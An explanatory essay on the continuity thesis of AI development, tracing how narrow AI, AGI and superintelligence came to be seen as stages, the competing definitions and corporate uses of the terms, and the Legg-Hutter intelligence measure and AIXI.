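# The continuity thesis of AI development: whether narrow AI, general intelligence and superintelligence are stages on one path

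## What the continuity thesis claims

The continuity thesis is the view that artificial intelligence (AI) develops along a single path, from narrow systems that do one job, through machines about as intelligent as a human, to machines that far exceed any human. Writers on AI often assume this picture without arguing for it. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), for example, explains AI in terms of "three levels of capability". In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel follow another philosopher, Susan Schneider, in calling the assumption common but mistaken. Whether it is mistaken depends on which of several claims the thesis is taken to make.

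### The three stages

Narrow AI is a system that performs one task or a small fixed set of tasks, however well. A familiar example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could only play chess. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make a legal chess move if someone holds a chessboard up to its camera, and add that even the best chess program cannot find its way to city hall.

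"Narrow" describes a system's range, not its skill. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), separates the two in a table with performance down one side and generality across the top. In the narrow column, Deep Blue is rated "Exceptional", which means at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, is rated one level higher at "Superhuman", above every human expert.

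Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. For example, an AGI working as a remote colleague could draft a contract, learn an unfamiliar accounting package from the manual, and notice that a customer's polite email is really a complaint. Each of these tasks is ordinary, but the system is general because it can do a wide range of them, including work that nobody prepared it for. The definition usually excludes physical work.

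Authors set different thresholds for AGI, so two people can agree about everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Morris and colleagues at DeepMind compare nine definitions and suggest that many best match a level they name "Competent AGI", which means at least as good as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. OpenAI's charter asks for systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a threshold the DeepMind group place two levels higher. Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), take a well-educated adult as the standard. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the DeepMind table offers a space in which to locate systems rather than a single threshold.

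Superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that far exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive domains. AlphaFold does not qualify because it is superhuman in only one domain. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a second DeepMind group, illustrates the level required with a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time. On these definitions, the gap between AGI and superintelligence is roughly the gap between one ordinary person and an entire research field. Morris and colleagues set a lower bar. Their top level requires a system to outperform every individual human across a wide range of tasks, with no mention of large organisations.

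The borders between the stages are unclear. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* lists ChatGPT as narrow AI, alongside the voice assistants Siri and Alexa. Morris and colleagues classify the 2023 version of ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI", the lowest level of general AI. Their choice is easier to defend, since a program that writes essays, corrects code and translates between languages is hardly limited to a small, fixed set of tasks. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) addresses the unclear border between narrow and general AI by proposing an extra stage between them.

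### Four claims in one thesis

The continuity thesis is that narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence are successive stages on one path of development. It combines at least four claims. The division and labels below are meant only to keep the arguments apart, and the people who argue about the thesis do not divide it this way.

The single-scale claim is that minds and machines can all be placed on one scale of intelligence, so it makes sense to ask whether a given machine is above or below a human being. *A Definition of AGI* relies on something like this claim when it gives each model one "AGI Score" between 0 and 100 per cent. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative for those who doubt the claim. It proposes testing systems on ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and plotting each result against a sample of human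 adults, which gives a profile of ten values with no total. Each value can vary continuously without producing a single ranking of systems, because a system with a better memory may reason worse.

The carry-over claim is that progress on narrow tasks is progress towards general intelligence. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil expected developers to refine and combine their methods until narrow AI became gradually less narrow. If the claim is right, Deep Blue's victory at chess brought AGI a little closer, but if it is wrong, chess programs can keep improving indefinitely without bringing AGI any closer.

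The smoothness claim is that capability grows in small steps, without a jump between stages. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it used to picture the arrival of AGI as a "discontinuous moment" but now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

The extension claim is that the process that produces human-level AI also leads to superintelligence. This is stronger than saying that superintelligence is possible. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes beyond AGI: more computing power and data for the same kind of system, a new paradigm in AI research, large collectives of AI agents, and AI that improves AI. If superintelligence required a new paradigm, it might still follow AGI, but the extension claim would be false.

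Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject another, and several people do. For example, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a companion page to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, combines a single scale with a jump along it. It describes AIs as smarter or less smart, but also warns that one missing piece, once a laboratory finds it, could make an AI pull away from the rest as humanity pulled away from the other animals.

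Some prominent researchers hold the reverse combination. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the intelligence of these systems is "not directly comparable to human intelligence". Yet he expects progress to continue until AI largely drives its own development. He argues that a system must surpass enough human abilities to be very useful or very dangerous, but need not match all of them. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who long led AI research at Meta, goes further and says that there is "no such thing as general intelligence", as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. He nevertheless expects machines to "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent", a remark that a commenter quotes in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*. LeCun thus expects something close to superintelligence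 while rejecting the concept of general intelligence, the stage that is supposed to precede it.

Other combinations of views are at least coherent. A person might think that researchers learned nothing about general intelligence from chess and protein folding, but that a different method will produce it. Or progress might continue smoothly to human level and stop there, for instance if the method depended on imitating human work.

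The independence has one limit, because intelligence can grow smoothly only if it is a quantity. A critic of the single scale can still ask whether progress is smooth, but only for particular abilities, such as translation or mathematical proof, and the answer may differ for each.

### Ranking and pace

People use the word "continuous" in two largely unrelated senses. In the first, intelligence comes in degrees, and every mind or machine has a position in a ranking. In the second, progress along that ranking continues at roughly the same rate. Chilson and Schwitzgebel attack only the ranking. They observe that an exponential curve of AI progress plots intelligence against time, and that it cannot be drawn unless intelligence has a linear order.

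The clearest case is the "intelligence explosion", the idea that machines able to design better machines would set off runaway improvement. An explosion contradicts a steady pace, but it still presupposes a ranking, since each machine must be more intelligent than the one that designed it. The philosopher David Thorstad, who argues against the idea, makes this dependence explicit in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He says any such hypothesis has three parts, which are a quantity, the claim that its growth accelerates, and the claim that this acceleration produces a break in human history. The quantity he examines is the general intelligence of artificial agents. Showing that no such quantity exists would therefore also be an objection to the explosion, but showing only that progress is slow would not count against the ranking.

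A smooth process can still be very fast. In *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Scott Alexander compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is at nearly the same height as the points a millimetre away, yet nobody would want to ski down it. He discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which progress is fast but has no sudden jumps. AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and significantly superhuman systems follow within another year.

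The essay *Continuity Assumptions* distinguishes a step function, which has a real break, from a very steep slope, which looks like a step from a distance but has points in between. In AI, those points would be actual systems, such as ones that reason generally but only within limits. One reader objected that a climb from a preschooler's level to superintelligence in 24 hours would be no different in practice from a break. The author replied that developers with fast enough oversight could stop partway up the slope, which is impossible with a step. The reply is sound, but it assumes that developers are watching and willing to stop.

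The same essay notes that whether progress looks smooth can depend on what it is plotted against. The progress of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, looks abrupt when plotted against time, but much less so when plotted against the effort that went into learning. A claim that AI progress is smooth is therefore incomplete unless it specifies both the ability and what it is plotted against.

### The positions, and what turns on them

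Defenders of one continuum, such as Genewein and colleagues, place human-level AI and superintelligence on a single range of machine intelligence with a theoretical upper limit, but accept that real systems will be uneven along the way. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell denies that narrow successes are steps toward general intelligence, and her paper *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) lists the supposed continuum between narrow and general intelligence as the first of four fallacies in the field. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there is no single scale, because intelligence consists of many abilities and any formula for adding them up is arbitrary. Some think general AI is already here. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made this claim about the leading language models in 2023, arguing that generality is what matters and the models had it. Morris and colleagues replied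 that generality counts only together with reliable performance.

The dispute matters partly because much planning treats AGI as a recognisable point on the path. Burnell and colleagues call it a "critical milestone", and Morris and colleagues note that some people use it to mark where extreme risks begin. If AI passes through a humanlike stage before it becomes superhuman, the arrival of that stage is a useful warning. Schneider, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel report, worries that people who wait for an AI that behaves just like a person may wait for something that never comes, and may miss a system that is far beyond humans in some respects and well below them in others. The same worry applies to AGI as a target, because a laboratory cannot say how near it is to a point that has no definite location.

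The smoothness claim bears on how to make AI safe. OpenAI reasons that if AGI comes as a sudden break, developers can only practise for the moment and treat today's weaker systems with outsized caution, as the company did in 2019 when it held back its language model GPT-2. If AGI is instead one system in a series, each release can teach developers how to make the next one safe. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that opposes the race to superintelligence, argues that this confuses smooth with slow. In forecasting, it says, "continuous" means only that progress stays on the trend one would have predicted. OpenAI also expects AI to start changing the world within a few years, and eventually to make it differ more from today's world than today's does from the world of the 1500s. The reply objects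 that being able to predict an upheaval of that size does not by itself make it safer.

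## How narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence became the standard three stages

The names of the three stages were introduced separately by a philosopher, a futurist, a writer on arms races and a small group of AI researchers, each for a different purpose. Some of these people did not think of the terms as stages. The terms became a sequence around 2014 and 2015, and AI companies have since used versions of it in contracts and statements of their goals.

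### One aim, and the retreat from it

The founders of the field used "AI" to mean general intelligence, so at first they did not need the word "general". According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the computer scientist John McCarthy coined the phrase "artificial intelligence" in a proposal for a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. McCarthy wrote the proposal, dated 31 August 1955, with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon. They conjectured that scientists could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it.

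The General Problem Solver, an early program named for its ambition, broke a goal into subgoals, and broke those down again until simple rules could deal with each piece. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, credit it with solving puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, but point out that it did no learning. Cyc, a project that began in the mid-1980s, aimed to write down all of common sense in formal logic. Encoding it all required so much work that the project soon drifted away from general intelligence.

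By then most of the field had already turned from general intelligence to specific domains and special-purpose solutions. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction last updated in 2026, dates the change to the 1970s and 1980s and attributes it partly to researchers recognising how hard the general problem was. The term "artificial intelligence" now covered both this specialised work and the very different work on general intelligence.

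### Strong, weak and narrow

The best-known early pair of labels, "strong" and "weak" (or "cautious") AI, comes from the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Weak AI is the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, for example by making hypotheses more exact. Strong AI is the view that a computer with the right program "really is a mind". Neither label referred to how many tasks a system could perform.

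These are views about whether a program can actually understand anything, and Searle defined the strong one in order to argue against it. They do not correspond to narrow and general AI. A chess program that truly understood chess would support the strong view even if it could do nothing else, but a machine that did every human job without understanding any of them would not.

Kurzweil kept the word "strong" but changed its meaning. Proulx (2007), summarising an article about Kurzweil's work, reports that Kurzweil used "strong AI" for systems that match or exceed human intelligence and "narrow AI" for the rest. Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought both terms to a large audience, but he had probably used them earlier. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel remembers Kurzweil using them when Goertzel was looking for a better term, which he thinks was around 2002. Goertzel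 also objects to "weak AI", the obvious opposite of "strong AI", because Deep Blue was "a rather strong chess player" and the term seemed needlessly insulting to the people who built existing systems.

"Narrow AI" was thus a politer term, and it suited Kurzweil's argument because he expected existing systems to become gradually less narrow. But "narrow" describes range and "strong" describes skill, two properties that Morris and colleagues later separated. Contrasting "narrow" with "strong" makes gaining range and gaining skill look like the same change.

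### "AGI" as a protest

Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad capabilities under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too provocative because, as he said in MIRI's interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), "narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense". He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the phrase, but unlike "strong AI", it avoided confusion with Searle's claim about minds and recalled the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

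Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, had used the term "artificial general intelligence" before Legg, in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a conference paper on how new technologies might set off an arms race. He meant "AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could do industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. This definition served his argument about war, for which it mattered whether a machine could run a factory or plan a battle. He said outright that such a machine need not be conscious or resemble a brain.

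Gubrud, the earliest known user of the term that now names the middle stage, also doubted that there would be a human-level stage. He reasoned that a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably already surpass human capability, because it would not tire and new copies would not need a 20-year education. He expected AI to develop through unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence".

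Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later, and his own circle spread the term. Their book came out in 2005 according to Goertzel and 2006 according to Wang. In its opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel complain that the vast majority of AI research has become "narrow AI", and that people treat work on general intelligence like work on a perpetual motion machine. They then question the assumption behind most narrow research that solving separate subproblems contributes significantly to solving the whole. They accept this "to a certain extent" but call it "not so true as is commonly believed". They argue that the best way to build one aspect of a mind in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it as part of an integrated system.

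This group rallied around the term. Wang says many of them regard AGI as simply the original AI, with a G added because problem-specific work had taken over the old name. They started their own conference series in 2008 and a journal in 2009. By using a new name, they claimed the founders' goal as their own and made "AI" as everyone else practised it a lesser category.

The people who popularized the contrast between narrow and general AI drew it partly to say that narrow work was a poor way to reach general AI. In the terms of the previous section, they doubted the carry-over claim. People who later described AI development in three stages kept the vocabulary without this objection, and treated narrow AI as the first stage, leading to general AI.

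AGI researchers also looked beyond human-level intelligence, but they gave that level no special importance. *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014), a survey of the field, describes its aim as intelligence "comparable to, and ultimately perhaps greater than, that of human beings". Wang and Goertzel, introducing a collection of papers on AGI, define it by the ability to generalise to fundamentally new areas and do not mention humans. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told the journalist George Musser for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). Goertzel has also published a formal definition that treats the generality of an intelligence and its degree as two separate dimensions, whereas the three stages lie along a single one.

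### How the third stage joined the other two

The idea of a machine far beyond human intelligence is older than the term AGI. The statistician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge made such machines the centre of his forecast of a technological "singularity", a point past which nobody can predict events. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularised the term now in common use.

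In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom worked with two stages, human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence, and argued that the second would probably follow soon after the first. Goertzel (2015), in a review article also called *Superintelligence*, says that Bostrom expected the gap to be years rather than decades, though many of the experts in the surveys he cited expected a longer one. Goertzel found almost nothing new in the book's main ideas, since Yudkowsky had already set out nearly all of them in essays and blog posts. Bostrom added the care of a professional philosopher and a tone that sober readers could take seriously. The book became a bestseller, and Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, list Sam Altman, Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel among its endorsers.

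Bostrom used the order of the stages to argue for caution. If superintelligence comes soon after human-level AI, then even a small chance of human-level AI in the near future is a reason to prepare for superintelligence now. The argument therefore also applies to people who doubt that AI will advance quickly.

The version most people know came a few months later, in January 2015, when the blogger Tim Urban published a long illustrated essay on his site Wait But Why. Drawing heavily on Kurzweil and Bostrom, he divided AI into artificial narrow intelligence (ANI), artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI). The matching names helped him explain the subject to beginners because they are easy to remember and make the stages look like three levels of the same thing.

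Within five years, authors in other fields could state the sequence as background. Stoimenova and Price (2020), in *Exploring the Nuances of Designing (with/for) Artificial Intelligence*, write that AI's development is "expected to occur in three stages", which they list as narrow (weak) AI, general (strong) AI, and superintelligence or the amplification of human intelligence. They do not say who expects this, and the source they cite is a book on designing AI products. They use "weak" and "strong", Searle's terms for two views about minds, as synonyms for "narrow" and "general". They define general AI, following Bostrom and Carl Shulman, as systems that "match or exceed" humans in virtually all domains of interest, a definition that a superintelligence would also meet. They add that AI may never reach the last two stages.

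Policy writers have used the order of the stages to argue that governments should pay attention to AGI. Glenn, in *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, a submission to the United Nations, argues that the initial conditions for AGI will determine whether superintelligence benefits humanity. That would make the middle stage the last good moment for governments to act. Other writers no longer distinguish the last two stages. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a publication of the US Marine Corps University, uses "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as two names for an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities. The Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean ASI.

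### What companies did with the stages

When AI companies adopted the terms, they wrote their own definitions. In *Pathways to AGI*, a University of Salford study, Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026) call these definitions "political instruments" because each directs attention to certain abilities and helps to justify a business model. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in terms of "economically valuable work", a standard that investors can understand and that makes a system that sells well look like progress. Google DeepMind refers to "most cognitive tasks", which suits a laboratory with a long record of research on learning and reasoning. Microsoft describes AGI as the point where AI "can match human performance at all tasks", but treats it as an intermediate stage.

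Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, avoids the term "AGI" and prefers "transformative AI". His test is whether an employer would hire an AI agent for a job after a trial, without knowing that it was an AI. By his definition, AI is transformative once agents can pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. This definition also uses money as the measure, but someone could carry out the test.

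Microsoft invested heavily in OpenAI under an agreement that excluded it from the benefits of AGI once OpenAI achieved it. Microsoft's access to the technology therefore depended on a term with no settled meaning. In December 2024 the news site TechCrunch reported that the two companies had a financial definition of AGI, with a threshold of $100 billion in profits, according to leaked documents.

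That threshold has little to do with generality. A company could earn the money from a set of narrow products, and a system as capable as any human could miss the threshold because it cost too much to run. Fletcher and Vu Khan ask whether the AI would have to generate the profit itself or whether ordinary product income would count. They estimate from the revenues of Microsoft's Copilot assistant that, if ordinary income counted, the threshold might be about ten years away, regardless of progress in AI research.

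In October 2025 the companies revised their agreement to require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. The revision also changed each side's rights after that point. Expert judgement is a better test of general intelligence than profit, although a panel would still have to choose among the competing definitions. Reasoning from the incentives, Fletcher and Vu Khan suggest that such a clause could reward both companies for postponing the question or keeping their claims vague.

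Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later sued it, claimed in a complaint filed in August 2024 that GPT-4 and two of its successors already amounted to a form of AGI. If a court had agreed, Microsoft would not have been entitled to use those models. People on each side of the dispute could therefore have a financial reason to place the same systems in different stages.

More recently, the stated goal has moved from general AI to superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 to build a safe superintelligence before selling anything. Fletcher and Vu Khan note that Altman, who runs OpenAI, increasingly speaks of superintelligence rather than AGI. In 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, announced the goal of "humanist superintelligence", meaning AI that goes far beyond human performance but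 stays "in service of people".

The adjective lets Microsoft aim as high as its competitors while presenting itself as the company that will keep the technology under control. Fletcher and Vu Khan think the wording usefully moves the question from whether anyone can reach AGI to what kinds of advanced capability a society can tolerate and govern. They also see a commercial benefit in any goal that lies just out of reach, because a company can market each small gain as a step towards it and leave harder matters such as auditing and liability for later. The terms are used loosely, though. Their chapter on Microsoft calls the goal "Human-level Superintelligence", which they say Microsoft defines as AI that can match human performance across all cognitive tasks, and by most definitions that is AGI.

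### The charge of inevitability

Some critics argue that the sequence makes a contested choice about AI's direction look inevitable. On this view, a company that says AGI comes next is presenting its plan as a forecast. The two studies that make this case most fully use different kinds of evidence.

Fisher and Severini, who work on politics at Georgetown University, used published texts to study the belief that AI will transform society. This belief is broader than the three stages but includes the step to AGI. They trace it back to Vinge, who wrote in 1983 that the technical process leading to the singularity "cannot yet be predicted" and was also "not important", since the outcome was certain either way. Kurzweil later called the singularity our "destiny", and Altman in 2021 described the coming future as "unstoppable". Fisher and Severini also found a much older example in the historian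 Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Bostrom is a harder case for Fisher and Severini because he rejected such extrapolations and relied on surveys of experts. They reply that the surveys reintroduce the same belief indirectly. In the more recent survey, only 31 per cent of those invited responded, and about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the polls' organisers had run. These figures are a good reason to distrust the sample, but they do not show that writers like Vinge had shaped the respondents' answers, which Fisher and Severini say is likely but do not test.

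Fisher and Severini are at least as critical of the sceptics. Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, holds that all growth levels off in an S-shaped curve. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72 per cent, but use in the United States has since passed 90 per cent. Fisher and Severini conclude that both camps rely on beliefs about history that no experiment can settle, and that people who think AGI is coming carry the heavier burden of proof. Their description of the two camps was more accurate in January 2025, when they wrote it, than it is now, because a person can now expect AGI on the basis of what current models do, without any theory of long-run history.

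Fletcher and Vu Khan traced today's AI products back to the decisions that made them possible, using contracts, court filings, policy papers and the technical summaries that companies publish with their models. They also mapped the careers of about 60 leading figures across some 40 organisations, and found that nearly every important model can be traced back through OpenAI, which had recruited many of its own people from a single research group, Google Brain. They conclude that management decisions mattered as much as technical breakthroughs, and that today's products were not inevitable. For example, OpenAI chose to offer its language model GPT-3 only as a paid online service. A volunteer group, EleutherAI, responded by trying to build an open equivalent, an approach that attracted far less money.

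The documents and the career map show that a small, closely connected group of people set the direction, but it is harder to tell from them what would have happened otherwise. A study that starts from the winners cannot easily show whether other approaches failed for lack of money or because they did not work as well. Fletcher and Vu Khan label some of their claims as hypotheses, including several about investors' motives.

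The three-stage picture can have a dubious history and still be accurate. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, began as one industry executive's extrapolation. Chip companies had a commercial interest in it and planned their work around it, and it held for decades, perhaps partly because they believed it. The forecast of AGI could come true in the same way. Fisher and Severini warn that if AGI does become inevitable, the main reason will be that enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. This is a serious point about responsibility, but it gives no reason to think the forecast false, and they say discrediting the forecast is not their main purpose.

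The criticism does weaken one common reason for believing in the three stages: that so many people describe AI that way. Most of them got the sequence, directly or indirectly, from the same few writers, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems. The criticism is also a reason to be cautious when a company announces that it has reached a stage, because the company may have chosen where that stage begins and may gain or lose money depending on whether it has been reached.

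Above all, the critics are right that "inevitable" is a stronger claim than the continuity thesis, which concerns where a path leads, not whether anyone has to follow it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had called in 2023 for a pause in training the largest models, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. That demand makes sense only to people who think that the present path may well lead to superintelligence and that governments and companies can stop.

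## The case for a single continuum

The arguments for placing all AI on one continuum have become more exact over time. Kurzweil described a trend in engineering, and Bostrom compared machines with a human baseline. Researchers at Google DeepMind now draw on a formula that in principle gives every possible agent a number on one scale.

### Kurzweil's broadening programs and Bostrom's baseline

Kurzweil thought that narrow AI in 2005 lacked range, though by his definition it already did its particular job at human level or better. In a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, he expected the range to come from ordinary work: refining existing methods, inventing new algorithms, and combining many methods in one intricate architecture. The result would have several ways of approaching each problem, "just as humans do". For example, a speech recogniser joined to a translator and a search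 engine can do more than any of them alone, and developers can keep adding parts. On this account, general intelligence needs no special ingredient, but Kurzweil's critics dispute whether such parts would ever add up to a person's flexibility.

Kurzweil based his dates on projections of computer hardware. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the calculation in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy about 10^17 computations per second by the early 2030s, and noted that the world already spent more than $100 billion a year on computing. Even if spending stayed at that level, one year's purchases would provide 10^25 computations per second. He combined such projections with a guess about how much machine computation would disrupt human society, and arrived at a singularity in about 2045.

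Bostrom was more interested in how machines compare with people. In 2014 he judged that even the best AI was far below ordinary people in general ability by any "reasonable metric". A machine might one day roughly match them. If its abilities kept growing, it would later match the combined intellect of humanity, and eventually reach "strong superintelligence", far beyond that. He was asking about machines with enough general intelligence to replace people "across the board". He knew that machines and animals already beat people at particular tasks, as calculators do at arithmetic and bats do at interpreting sonar.

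This argument depends heavily on the phrase "reasonable metric". While machines are far below people, every sensible way of weighing abilities ranks them lower, so nobody needs to choose among metrics. Near parity, sensible metrics can disagree, because a machine will overtake people much sooner on a metric that gives a lot of weight to arithmetic than on one that favours conversation.

### From AGI to superintelligence

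Genewein and colleagues make the fullest current statement of the case in *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026). They set AGI at the level of the median person and point out that current models are already superhuman in many respects, so the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks. A system becomes an AGI when its weaker abilities catch up with an ordinary person's.

Their standard for superintelligence is a system that outperforms tens of thousands of experts who have ten years and the technology of 2010. The date is fixed because better tools make people more capable, so a standard based on human performance would otherwise keep rising. Without the limits on time and technology, a team could even match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer.

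Genewein and colleagues considered another definition, under which a system is superintelligent once a large group of humans cannot improve its performance. They rejected it partly because it is harder to meet, perhaps much harder if people can use AI to amplify their own abilities. It could also mislead people into thinking that humans would be obsolete, when they would still be needed to get results that people find worthwhile. A system that performs at expert level across a broad range of tasks, but no higher, falls between AGI and superintelligence on their definitions.

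The report does not draw exact borders, on the view that if intelligence forms a continuum, it is enough for AGI and superintelligence to lie far apart on it. At the far end it places "universal AI", a theoretical agent that no real machine can equal. Both the continuum and its endpoint come from a definition of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote the report, had published almost twenty years earlier.

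### The Legg-Hutter measure

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compared definitions of intelligence from psychology and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then defined each part mathematically.

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, earning a reward when it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head. If they are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess. Legg and Hutter think that almost any game, puzzle or test fits this framework, since whoever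 designs the environment decides what earns a reward.

The measure is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward in the same way.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which the total cannot exceed 1.
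- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it to a chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ is the sum over all computable environments, which are those whose probabilities a computer program could work out.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

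In words, an agent's intelligence is its average success across all computable environments, with simple environments counting for more.

Some weighting is unavoidable, because nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the data is preferable. Intelligence tests already depend on this principle. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will on average do well on Legg and Hutter's measure.

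Legg and Hutter's measure ranks Deep Blue below a very basic learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. Deep Blue plays chess superbly, but chess has little weight in the measure because it takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue scores almost nothing in other environments. The learner's score rises if it remembers two steps instead of one, and again if it plans two steps ahead. Narrow AI therefore has a place on the scale, near the bottom, however well it does its one job.

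They were much less sure where people would rank. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses, so they wondered whether a person would score very highly compared with some learning algorithms. This uncertainty is awkward for the three-stage picture, because the human level is its middle stage.

### AIXI, the top of the scale

AIXI, an agent Hutter described before he and Legg published the measure, has the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world and initially gives each one the weight 2^(−K(μ)). After each observation, it raises the weights of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lowers the others. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward across all the hypotheses, taking into account everything that might follow.

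AIXI scores highest on the measure because it is defined to maximise average reward under the same weights. Legg and Hutter say they derived the measure from the theory of AIXI. The continuum therefore has a mathematically exact endpoint, but that endpoint is not independent evidence that the scale is the right one.

An agent can have the highest average score without winning every test. Hibbard (2014) remarks in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI. Google's driving system starts with considerable knowledge about roads, which AIXI would have to learn while driving. Genewein and colleagues respond to such comparisons by pointing out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so a fair test would first give it the same training data. Even then, a more specialised algorithm might beat it on a particular benchmark. AIXI is certain to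 do better only when the set of tests is broad enough.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K. Finding the shortest program that describes an environment would require running all the shorter candidates to see what they produce. Some of them would run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine which. A search can keep finding shorter descriptions, but there is no general way to confirm that it has found the shortest. Even if K were available, AIXI's planning would take an impossible amount of computation.

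Programs can approximate AIXI, however, and the approximations improve with more computing power. Genewein and colleagues think this suggests that intelligence is a continuous quantity that rises with computation, given the right algorithms. They concede that the simplest approximations need very rapidly growing resources to improve steadily. In their view, a large model that learns to predict text from across the internet is doing a limited version of what AIXI does when it predicts its environment. If so, today's methods might take AI far along this continuum, though Genewein and colleagues call the arguments for this "neither complete nor conclusive".

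### The choice of reference machine

The best-known objection to the measure is that K depends on the choice of reference machine, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. A toy example with three environments shows why this matters.

Suppose environments A, B and C have complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits on one reference machine, which gives them weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist earns the full reward of 1 in A and nothing in B or C, while a generalist earns 0.5 in all three. Now suppose a second machine reverses the complexities, so that A takes 3 bits and C takes 1.

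| Agent | Reward in A, B and C | Total on the first machine | Total on the second machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Generalist | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |

The specialist is more intelligent on the first machine and much less intelligent on the second, although neither agent has changed.

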